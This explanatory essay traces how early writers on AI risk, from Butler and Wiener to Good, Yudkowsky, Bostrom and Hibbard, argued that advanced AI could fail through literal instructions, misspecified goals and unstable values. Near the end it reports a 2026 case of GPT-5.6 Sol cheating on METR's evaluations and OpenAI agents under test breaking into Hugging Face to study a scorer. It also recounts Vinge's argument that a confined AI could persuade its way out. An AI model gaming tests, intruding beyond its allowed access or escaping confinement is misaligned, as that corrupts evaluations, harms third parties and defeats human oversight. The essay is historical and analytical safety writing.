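# How early writers on AI risk described the ways advanced AI could fail

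## Who the early writers were and what they meant by advanced AI

The early writers on AI risk were a small number of mathematicians, engineers, philosophers and novelists who, between about 1950 and 2008, tried to work out what could go wrong if people built a machine far more capable than themselves. They had no such machine to study, so they argued from game-playing programs, the theory of rational choice, evolution and stories. The machine they had in mind is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work.

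The early writers repeatedly asked two questions. The first was whether a faulty AI would stop, act at random, or competently pursue something its makers did not want. The second was how a rational AI would treat its makers and any other AIs it met, and in particular whether it would defer to them or cooperate with them.

The period begins with Alan Turing's papers and talks of about 1950. It ends in 2008 because the main arguments were by then in print in the form that later work cites. Several of the names now used for those arguments came later, including the best known, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2012.

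### From Butler to Vinge

The forerunner is the English novelist Samuel Butler, who was living in New Zealand when he sent a letter to the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pen name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines* (Butler, 1863), treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than animals had. Butler wrote that people were "creating our own successors" and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. In the preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, Butler recalled the letter as the first part of the book he wrote.

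Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science, took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed that machines could learn, and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. They would soon surpass human abilities, so that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

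Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can produce more than people put into them. His example was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. His main worry was that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task before its operators understand what it is doing. They would then not know when to turn it off, even if they could reach the switch.

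I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced the intelligence explosion argument, which most later writers built on.

By the 1980s, some writers on the subject expected advanced AI within decades. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, accepted that superhuman intelligences were coming and posed a threat, but thought people could contain them with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was more fatalistic. In a 1988 passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but urged building them anyway. He argued that a virus, an asteroid or the dying sun would eventually destroy any culture that had stopped growing, and he saw the machines as the way to keep growing.

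Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the subject its most famous term, "the Singularity", meaning the point at which intelligences greater than human begin to drive progress and human forecasting fails. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. He also rejected Drexler's barriers. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have ample time to think up "helpful advice" that leads to his release. Vinge also thought that any rules built into the machine's mind that were strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able, so competition would favour the dangerous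 models. Both replies are arguments from analogy, and the first also assumes that the prisoner wants to get out.

### The mailing lists and the institutes

In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to e-mail. The Extropians list, launched in 1991, gathered people who hoped that technology would remove the limits on human life and intelligence. The surviving selection from one debate there, in September 1998, ranges from careful economics to a mock-biblical history of the argument and a post that settles the open questions by flipping a coin (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Robin Hanson, an economist, spent much of the debate trying to get Vinge to say exactly what he meant by "singularity". He gave up, complaining that the word seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge thought a very fast takeoff was most likely, but his second guess was that no Singularity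 would happen at all, because people would never learn to manage such complicated software.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most confident participant in that exchange. He wrote that, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a greater-than-human intelligence running within five years. He expected the Singularity between one hour and one year after that. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), the institute set out to build advanced AI and only later turned to its dangers. Yudkowsky called his goal Friendly AI, an AI whose actions reliably benefit people and do not harm them, and he set out a design for one in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He also ran a second mailing list, SL4, for people whom superintelligence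 no longer startled. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale of how startling a person finds ideas about the future.

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and brought the arguments made on mailing lists into academic philosophy. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AIs with very different aims would develop the same few "drives", including self-preservation.

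### The intelligence explosion

Good presented the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In his scenario, somebody builds a machine that is good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars. An "explosion" follows, and people hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives a fuller version of the argument, which has the following steps.

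1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine can do the same in its turn.
5. So machine intelligence runs away and leaves human intelligence far behind.

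The third step follows from the definition. The argument depends mainly on the first step and on the move from the fourth to the fifth. Good had a rough economic argument for the first. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody would bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine that only matched human intelligence would be a poor buy, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money.

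For the move to the fifth step he offered very little. A chain of improvements explodes only if each one does not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Yudkowsky's version, which Hanson quoted on the Extropians list, makes the assumption visible. Suppose that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that computers as intelligent as people then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on:

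2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and on paper computing power becomes infinite.

Hanson noted that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the time hardware took to double. He doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve that time. He added that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback and did not think it a plausible forecast, partly because it left out improvements in the quality of thought. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and asked why adding AI to that loop should make growth explosive when it had so far been only exponential.

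Hanson's figures seriously weaken the case for the halving. They weaken Good's own argument less, because they come from a world in which the designers themselves stayed the same. The figures therefore give no evidence on the returns to better designers. Years later, in a paper that begins from Good's 1965 paragraph, Yudkowsky still treated those returns as an open problem.

Good saw early that an intelligence explosion could end badly. In 1959 he wrote that it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He added that the change might be abrupt, because if an artificial brain is not much use until it nears a critical size, there will be little time between having no very good machine and having a great many. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent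 machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He valued it at a megakeynes, a million times the estimated worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, "although the sign is uncertain". He did not explain on either occasion how to give a machine an aim or make it docile. Vinge complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

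### Programs with goals

The writers of about 2000 had a definite picture of how a machine might hold an aim. They imagined a program that people design and write, with a distinct part, the goal system, that holds its aims and ranks possible actions by them. Burden and colleagues trace this to a wider habit in AI research of modelling a system as a rational agent that maximises expected value. For each action *a* the agent considers the possible outcomes *o*, multiplies the probability of each by its worth, and adds up the results:

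expected value of *a* = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. The function U defines its aims. A programmer could in principle read or correct this function, and could also get it wrong.

Most of the later arguments depend on the distinction between final goals, which are pursued for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which are pursued only because they serve another goal. Suppose a woman saves money for a train ticket because she wants to see her sister. Seeing her sister is a final goal, while saving the money and buying the ticket are instrumental goals. If her sister moved in next door, she would still want to see her but would have no reason to buy the ticket. In his texts from about 2001, Yudkowsky called final goals "supergoals" and instrumental goals "subgoals".

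The program in this picture could also rewrite its own code. A human engineer has to work with the brain she has, but a program that understands its own design can replace a slow part with a faster one and then use the faster version to look for the next change. This is Good's intelligence explosion within a single machine. Self-rewriting also makes the goal system especially important, because every later version inherits it, along with any mistakes in it, unless some version changes it.

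Today's leading systems are built differently. Engineers train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human-written text. They then train it further by reinforcement, adjusting the numbers so that outputs which score well become more likely. Nobody writes a function U into the finished system, and nobody can simply read one off from it. If the system has aims, they came from training, and researchers have to infer them from its behaviour or from close study of its inner workings. It has also learned from a great deal of human writing about what is good and bad before anyone gives it a task, which the designed program of 2001 would not have done. An early argument that depends on a programmer writing down the wrong goal therefore has to be recast as an argument about training before it applies to such a system. An argument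 that assumes only that the AI pursues some goal competently applies more easily, though how far a trained network fits that description is disputed.

In some ways, the earliest writers described AI that was more like today's than later writers did. In 1965 Good expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement from an instructor, much as a child is taught, and he thought it would need to be very good at using ordinary language. Wiener's example was also a program that learned. The idea of an AI with an explicit goal system comes mainly from the years around 2000 and shouldn't be attributed to all the writers covered here.

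### What survives of the record

Much of this literature never appeared in a journal, and some of it barely survives. Turing's talk *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* survives in typescripts, and the Turing archive lists two versions, dated only "c. 1951". Yudkowsky published his early work himself online and has since disowned most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete. In its early years, the Extropians list was private by agreement among its subscribers. Muehlhauser wrote that this privacy ended in 1998, but when a reader pointed out that the archive held posts from 1996 and 1997, he replied that he had probably got the year wrong. A post's date may also not show when an idea first appeared. For example, Hal Finney's post of 7 September 1998 on whether people could understand posthuman minds was a repost of something he had sent in July.

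Claims about who thought of something first are therefore weak, even for famous texts. Burden and colleagues credit the intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper, but Good had made the argument at IBM more than six years earlier. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to it in his 1949 lectures, where he described a threshold of complexity above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves. The word "singularity" also goes back to von Neumann, but only through a colleague's paraphrase of a conversation, and Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress. Writers usually cite Vinge's 1993 essay, but his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the magazine *Omni* from ten years earlier.

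Some of these ideas appeared earlier in fiction. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program improves itself, gathers computing power, protects its own existence and fakes its death, three decades before Omohundro described self-preservation and resource acquisition in a paper. But a novelist can present an idea without arguing for it, and the argument usually matters more for the questions here. The selection of early sources is also biased. One reader objected that Muehlhauser's timeline left out the many people who found the whole prospect unconvincing. When Muehlhauser asked for criticism from before 1993 to add, the reader replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea in print until it has become popular.

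## Machines that follow instructions too literally

The oldest of the early arguments concerns a machine that works exactly as built and carries out its makers' instruction, but produces a result they never wanted. This is a goal-directed failure, meaning that the system competently pursues an aim its makers did not want. In an incoherent failure, such as a crash, the system's actions serve no consistent aim.

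### Wiener's tales of granted wishes

In his 1960 article on automation, Wiener made the argument using old stories about magic, which he noted tends to be literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man gets a talisman that grants three wishes and wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives and tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is sending £200 as a consolation. The man wishes his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to make it go away.

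Wiener's business example was a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The program works as written, but it maximizes output when the owner wanted profit, and making more bottles increased his profit only while he could sell them.

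Wiener was more worried about machines that learn when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on war games. If a game's rules for deciding who has won differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. This is the closest of Wiener's examples to how engineers train AI now, because the machine learns whatever earns points.

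A wrong instruction leads to disaster only if nobody catches it soon enough. If the owner of the bottle factory checked the warehouse every Friday, he would lose only a week's bottles. Wiener's argument therefore also depends on his premise that a machine may work too fast for people to understand and correct it in time. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. The operator of a fast machine similarly lacks the information needed to control it while it runs. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

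### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the checkers program that Wiener had used as his example of a machine that outplays its programmer. The tribute *Arthur Samuel* credits him with the best work of the period on making computers learn from experience. He published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science* on 16 September 1960, about four months after it appeared.

Arthur Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, in an extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He said that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise believes either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

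Wiener's article opens with the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People inferred from this that a machine must always stay open to human interference, and Wiener rejected that inference.

Samuel's argument depends on what "put in" means. He gave his checkers program a set of factors to consider and a method for adjusting how much each one counted, but he did not give it the weights it ended up with, and people who played against it found its tactics original. His argument shows that the programmer's rules cause everything the machine does, but not that the programmer foresaw the results. A programmer who doesn't foresee them has no reason to step in.

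The bottle factory is an even stronger objection to Samuel's argument, because Wiener can accept all of Samuel's premises and the example still holds. The factory has no will and its aim is the one the owner put in, yet the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel found it reassuring that a machine would derive its "subsidiary intentions", which later writers called instrumental goals, by rule. Later writers worried about this because a machine may derive a harmful means from a harmless end.

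Samuel's reply works better against some of Wiener's other remarks. In a 1949 essay that Vice later excerpted, Wiener warned that the genie would not willingly go back into the bottle, and that people had no reason to expect learning machines to treat them kindly. In 1960 he compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who dominates his duller Roman master. Both comparisons suggest that the machine has wishes of its own, and Samuel was right to object to this because Wiener didn't explain where those wishes would come from.

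Samuel's view did not soften with time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on Wiener's 1952 paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He considered those fears largely unjustified. But he also pointed out that Wiener's calm in 1952 had rested partly on the belief that computers would always be severely limited, and that advances in hardware had since made this belief outdated. In his covering letter, Samuel supposed that the newest developments would have made Wiener's obsession worse.

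In the 1952 paper, Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This is very close to Samuel's position, and it also fairly describes the bottle factory.

### A directive to guard people from harm

Giving the machine a better purpose, such as human welfare, can also fail, as Jack Williamson imagined in his novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947). Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* recounts how Williamson's robots follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist.

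The directive sounds kind, but its instructions to obey people and to guard them from harm can conflict. If a man wants to climb a mountain, a robot that obeys him has to let him go, and a robot that guards him has to stop him. The directive doesn't specify which instruction takes precedence. If guarding always does, the robots must stop nearly everything people do, because nearly all of it carries some risk. People who fight the robots put themselves in danger, so an operation that removes their wish to fight makes them safer. The robots never do anything the directive clearly forbids, but its wording omits everything people value besides safety, including the freedom to take risks. Muehlhauser counts the story as an early example of what Bostrom later called "perverse instantiation".

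The story is weak evidence about real machines because Williamson chose how his robots would interpret the directive, and he could just as easily have written robots that put obedience above safety. He shows that a short, well-meant rule can be interpreted in a terrible way, but gives no reason to expect a machine to interpret it that way.

### The Riemann hypothesis example

The next example at least supplies a reason. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described an AI whose makers ask it to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns the entire Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. He gave the example one sentence, but it rests on several assumptions:

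1. The AI's only final goal is to solve the problem.
2. More computing power makes success more likely.
3. Planets, and the people on them, consist of matter that could become computers.
4. The AI is able to carry out the conversion.
5. Nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

The expected-value rule shows how little the AI needs to gain. Let U be 1 if it solves the problem and 0 if it does not, and suppose it has a 99.0% chance with existing computers and a 99.1% chance with the whole Solar System:

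existing computers: 0.990 × 1 = 0.990

whole Solar System: 0.991 × 1 = 0.991

The AI chooses the option with the larger number, even though it kills everyone on Earth, because U has no term for their deaths. If the designers subtracted anything more than 0.001 for killing everyone, the AI would choose the existing computers. This disaster is therefore easy to prevent once somebody has thought of it, but the designers would have to think of every other disaster as well.

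The instruction is also better than those in the older stories, because it asks for something mathematicians want, a solution, rather than unlimited bottles. The harm comes from how the AI pursues the solution, as in the better-known example of an AI that makes paperclips. The most doubtful assumptions are that the AI has only one goal and that it can dismantle planets. Limiting the request, for example to a month's work on one computer, would remove much of the AI's reason to seize more hardware.

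Yudkowsky had an unnamed sceptic raise the example as an attack on some one-paragraph definition of friendliness, and did not offer it as a prediction. He replied that the example frightens people only because everyone in the room, including the sceptic, can see that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. People evidently use some complicated mental machinery to make that judgement. If designers could build an AI that fully understood this machinery, he wrote, they might not need to compromise on the design at all.

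Later writers often credit the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, though Yudkowsky did not name him. The closest passage in Minsky's own writing is a discussion of machine goals in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky 1984). He mentions Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, "The Monkey's Paw" and *With Folded Hands* there, but not the Riemann hypothesis or a machine that seizes matter for computing. He may have used the example in a talk or in conversation. Minsky certainly had the general worry by 1984, and the example was in circulation by 2001, but this does not establish that he invented it.

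In the epilogue, Minsky also expected that people would stop spelling out procedures for computers and instead express what they wanted, in words, gestures or examples, to huge programs that understood intentions and wrote the code themselves. He saw that the more freedom people gave such a program in choosing its methods, the more they risked a misreading that they might notice too late. He also doubted that people have clear wishes to communicate, because he thought they tell themselves that they know what they want and just can't express it, when their wishes are actually mixed. He suggested that a genie's first customer would ask it to tell him what he wanted most. If Minsky was right, even a machine that understands people perfectly will sometimes have no definite wish to carry out.

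### Djinns and golems

Later in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky sorted stories about misread orders by the cause of the misreading. A djinn fully understands its orders but resents them. It has to obey the letter of a wish, so it picks a reading that suits its own desires. A man who wishes for youth becomes an infant, and a man who wishes for a long life becomes a Galápagos tortoise. A golem has no such desires and fails to understand its orders. A golem told to dig a ditch digs one ten miles long, and a golem told to polish the dishes polishes them until they are as thin as paper. Yudkowsky took both golem examples from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*.

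He pictured a wish as a region in the space of possible interpretations. Readings near the centre fit both the letter and the spirit of the wish, while those around the edge fit only the letter. The djinn's desires push it towards the edge. The golem cannot tell the centre from the edge, so it ends up at a more or less random point. Wiener had mixed the two together. His list of tales about literal-minded magic includes the genie of the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, even though that genie's problem is malice.

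Yudkowsky thought that worries about djinns mostly came from imagining AIs as resentful humans. He had less to say against the golem, though he made fun of films in which an AI disastrously misreads its mission but has no trouble with spoken English. His main reply to both was that human minds avoid the problem, so it can't be a feature of minds in general. When people decide to cross a street, they do not pave it over, spend the rest of their lives crossing it or turn the universe into crossable streets. He concluded that designers should build an AI that contains whatever produces human wishes, instead of adding subclauses to their orders.

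The street example shows that a mind can interpret its own wishes sensibly, but an AI has to interpret somebody else's, which Yudkowsky admitted is a different matter. A larger problem is that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. The AI in the Riemann example could understand human judgement completely and know that everyone would be horrified, yet go ahead because its goal refers only to the hypothesis. Better understanding would fix a golem that takes its instructions too literally, but not a system with a different goal, which could be dangerous without resenting anyone. Yudkowsky briefly mentioned this possibility in 2001, describing an AI with an unforeseen tendency that is nothing like a human motive, and he considered it one of the better speculations.

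Yudkowsky made this problem central to a later essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The essay describes an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until events match what its user has specified. The user wants his aged mother out of a burning building. As a safeguard, the device assigns a huge negative value to any future in which he presses its Regret Button. A burning beam falls on him as he reaches for the button. He never presses it, so this future scores very well. The device has satisfied the safeguard to the letter, like any other instruction, without misunderstanding him or wishing him harm. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe with such a genie, and that the only powerful genie worth having is one that a person can safely ask to do whatever he ought to wish for.

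### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a superintelligence that would learn its aims instead of being given them in words. It would learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as its reward, and would use built-in recognition of faces, voices and body language to tell when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected in a draft paper that such a machine might fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces, since those could trigger the reward too.

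Yudkowsky compared this to a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect cloudy days. He later admitted, in a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), that he had found no first-hand report of the experiment and that it may never have happened.

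In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell the two apart, but that the outcome depends on whether it puts them in different classes when it decides what to reward.

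He illustrated the point with an imaginary set of training data. The AI sees three human smiles labelled "plus" and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, labelled "minus". Later it meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. Its makers want it to mark only the two human smiles as plus, but a rule that marks all five as plus fits the training data just as well, because that data contained no smiley faces. The 18 items can be divided into two classes in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways, and the items alone don't show which division the makers had in mind. That information has to come from the training examples and the way the AI generalises from them, not from more computing power.

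Hibbard agreed that "classify" was the better word but rejected the conclusion. He argued that people broadly agree about what counts as a human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. By then he had withdrawn the idea of built-in recognition. In his 2004 design, signs of agreement from humans would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would then train its actions. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could just as well build tiny molecular speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

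Hibbard was right about what a capable machine could learn. Today's models learn from human writing and images, and can easily tell a cartoon smile from a happy person. But this solves less of the problem than he thought, because the signal used to train a system can be much cruder than the system's own understanding. Developers now often build something like his two layers, training one model to predict which answers people will approve of and using its scores to train another. If the second model finds answers that score well but that people would reject on a closer look, training will reinforce those answers even if the model understands the difference.

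Hibbard also proposed a list of repairs. The machine should value dead people as if they were maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill unhappy ones, and it should combine people's happiness by something like an average, so that it gains nothing by changing their number. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs. Each repair closes a loophole that somebody has already noticed, like the subclauses in a carefully worded wish. Hibbard thought that nobody could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so a design that made friendliness more likely was about the best anyone could do. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in his own early work, *Creating Friendly AI*, that he would still call correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

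### Philosophical and technical failure

In 2008 Yudkowsky divided AI failures into philosophical ones, in which the designers choose the wrong target, and technical ones, in which the system does not do what they expected. The bottle factory, the war game and Williamson's robots are philosophical failures. The tank detector is a technical failure, because the researchers wanted the right thing but were wrong about what their network had learned. Hibbard's smiling machine could be either. It is a philosophical failure if its designers set out to maximise smiles, and a technical one if they wanted happy people and wrongly believed that the machine had learned to recognise them.

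The tank detector and the bottle factory need different remedies. Testing the detector on photographs of tanks on sunny days would have revealed its flaw. Counting bottles would never reveal the factory's flaw, because that test has the same mistake as the owner's instructions.

In a commentary printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen found the division hard to dispute but not very useful, and compared it to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. He wanted to know which engineering path would lead to superhuman AI, since a system that reasons from explicit rules will probably fail differently from one that learns from the bottom up. His objection has become stronger since then. A company that trains a neural network chooses a training signal, but the network may learn to pursue something else that produced the same scores during training. When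 such a system misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether the company chose the wrong signal or the network learned the wrong thing from it.

### Models that cheat on tests

Engineers call it reward hacking when a trained system gets a high score in a way its makers did not want. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave about 71 hours.

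The model cheated often enough that METR could not give a single reliable estimate of its ability, but the spread does not show that it cheated most of the time. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a modest number of disputed runs can change the estimate substantially. METR did not regard the June figures as robust.

A model that can complete a job that takes a skilled person 11 hours can presumably tell what the job is, so a golem's lack of understanding is a poor explanation for its cheating. A djinn's resentment isn't needed to explain the figures either. More likely, training rewarded high scores, and the model acquired a tendency to seek them by whatever route worked. Wiener's war game describes the same failure on a much larger scale. This explanation also fits Samuel's claim that the machine's aims come from people, although nobody at OpenAI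 needed to intend the cheating for the training to produce it.

In METR's case, the cheating spoiled a measurement, but METR could identify it and score the runs again. Wiener's other condition, that people understand too late to step in, came closer to being met the following month. OpenAI agents under test broke into the company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked, and OpenAI traced the attack to them only after it was over.

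## Whether intelligence alone would lead an AI to good values

A system can understand exactly what its makers want and still pursue something else. But some early writers thought that a superintelligence that started with a bad aim would see that it was bad and drop it, much as a thoughtful person can outgrow the prejudices she was raised with. If they were right, designers could concentrate on making the machine intelligent and let it work out its own values.

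The argument runs as follows.

1. Some acts are right and others are wrong, whatever anyone happens to think.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will find out which are which.
3. An agent that finds this out will be moved to act on it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent AI will act rightly, whatever aim it started with.

The argument therefore depends on premises about moral truth, its discovery, and the motivation to act on it. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe. Acting rightly might not require keeping them alive, and an AI could do a great deal of harm before it became intelligent enough to recognize what is right.

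In 1982 Good suggested building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve ethics. His plan doesn't depend on the premise about motivation, because the machine only has to find the answer and people could act on it themselves. But people would have to build a machine that waits for the question and answers it honestly before they had the answer themselves, and a machine with a bad aim might have good reason to lie.

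### The exchange of December 1998

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, and Yudkowsky, who was 19, argued about these premises on the Extropians mailing list. They began with whether to delay the Singularity. Bostrom felt pretty sure that people should wait a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving it. Yudkowsky answered on 4 December 1998 that people could leave such judgements to the superintelligences. He argued that the moral case for human survival would bind them too, but only if it was correct.

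Yudkowsky argued as though an objective morality existed, but he insisted that nobody yet knew what it was. He would say only that torturing innocent people for a little fun was "not right", with at least 90% probability. He feared that the human wish to survive was a moral error, comparable to the old belief that the Earth is flat. He was less sure that superintelligences would act on the morality they found. If morality did not bind them, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way to find out whether it would except by trying.

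Bostrom replied that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that he saw no level of intelligence above which this would stop being possible. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise good and bad, but he considered whether it would act accordingly a separate question. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences.

On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the designers got the values wrong. An AI that highly valued human survival but defined "human" too rigidly might keep people alive forever and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He wanted designers to program an AI to seek correct answers instead of giving it a particular set. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans. The next day,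 in a reply to another list member, Billy Brown, Yudkowsky agreed that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on an AI that rewrites itself, and added that he would trust an AI over any human, including himself.

His example of endless boredom is a good objection to a badly worded value, but it also applies to his own proposal. People would have to write the instruction "seek correct answers" too, and they could get it wrong. In his later Riemann hypothesis example, the AI kills everyone to get a correct answer.

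Bostrom (1998) argued on 7 December that people use words such as "good" and "right" in ways that imply some moral system, even if nobody has written it down. He thought a superintelligence could work out what that system was and how people meant it to apply to particular cases. The designers would still have to choose a moral system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." As a safeguard, he suggested a clause that would let people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He also argued for sparing humanity as moral insurance, since the universe had ample resources and human life might turn out to have great moral value after all.

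None of this required moral truths that hold independently of what people think, and in a post of 9 December Bostrom said he was not claiming there were any. He accepted the weaker premise that a superintelligence could learn what people mean by their moral words, but denied that this knowledge would motivate it. On 8 December he had told another member, John Clark, that the trick was to choose values so that superintelligences wouldn't want to hurt anyone, and wrote that police are unnecessary if nobody wants to commit crimes.

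### The "Posthuman mind control" thread

The argument resumed in February 1999, when Brown objected to a draft FAQ that proposed giving posthumans, a term that here covered superintelligent AIs, a human-friendly moral code. Brown called this mind control and predicted it would fail in the long run. On 23 February Bostrom compared the proposal to parents rightly teaching their children good values. He added that, by definition, a being with a fundamental value doesn't want to change it. People know that evolution gave them their survival instinct, but few try to get rid of it. In a passage that Brown quoted the next day, Bostrom said he was happy for the AI to think about morality and to be able to change its fundamental values, because it would not want to change them.

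Brown expected a self-improving AI to improve its goals along with everything else. On 25 February Bostrom made his best argument in the thread by asking, "Improve according to what standard?" An AI whose only goal is to make bottles might expect to make a million if it keeps that goal and a thousand if it adopts human welfare instead. By its present standard, the change would mean 999,000 fewer bottles, so it refuses. It may know that people would consider human welfare the better goal, but it judges the change only by the number of bottles.

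Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a mind governed by a top-level goal. In a post the same day, he claimed that he could write an AI that would run without initial goals. He argued that an AI's choices follow from its reasoning, so they will change as its reasoning improves, and an absolutely constant goal system is an illusion. He thought this was true even if morality was subjective. Two days later Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, and that nothing can act with a purpose unless it is trying to reach some outcome. He separated goals from emotions, giving the example of a shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still wants to defeat the enemy.

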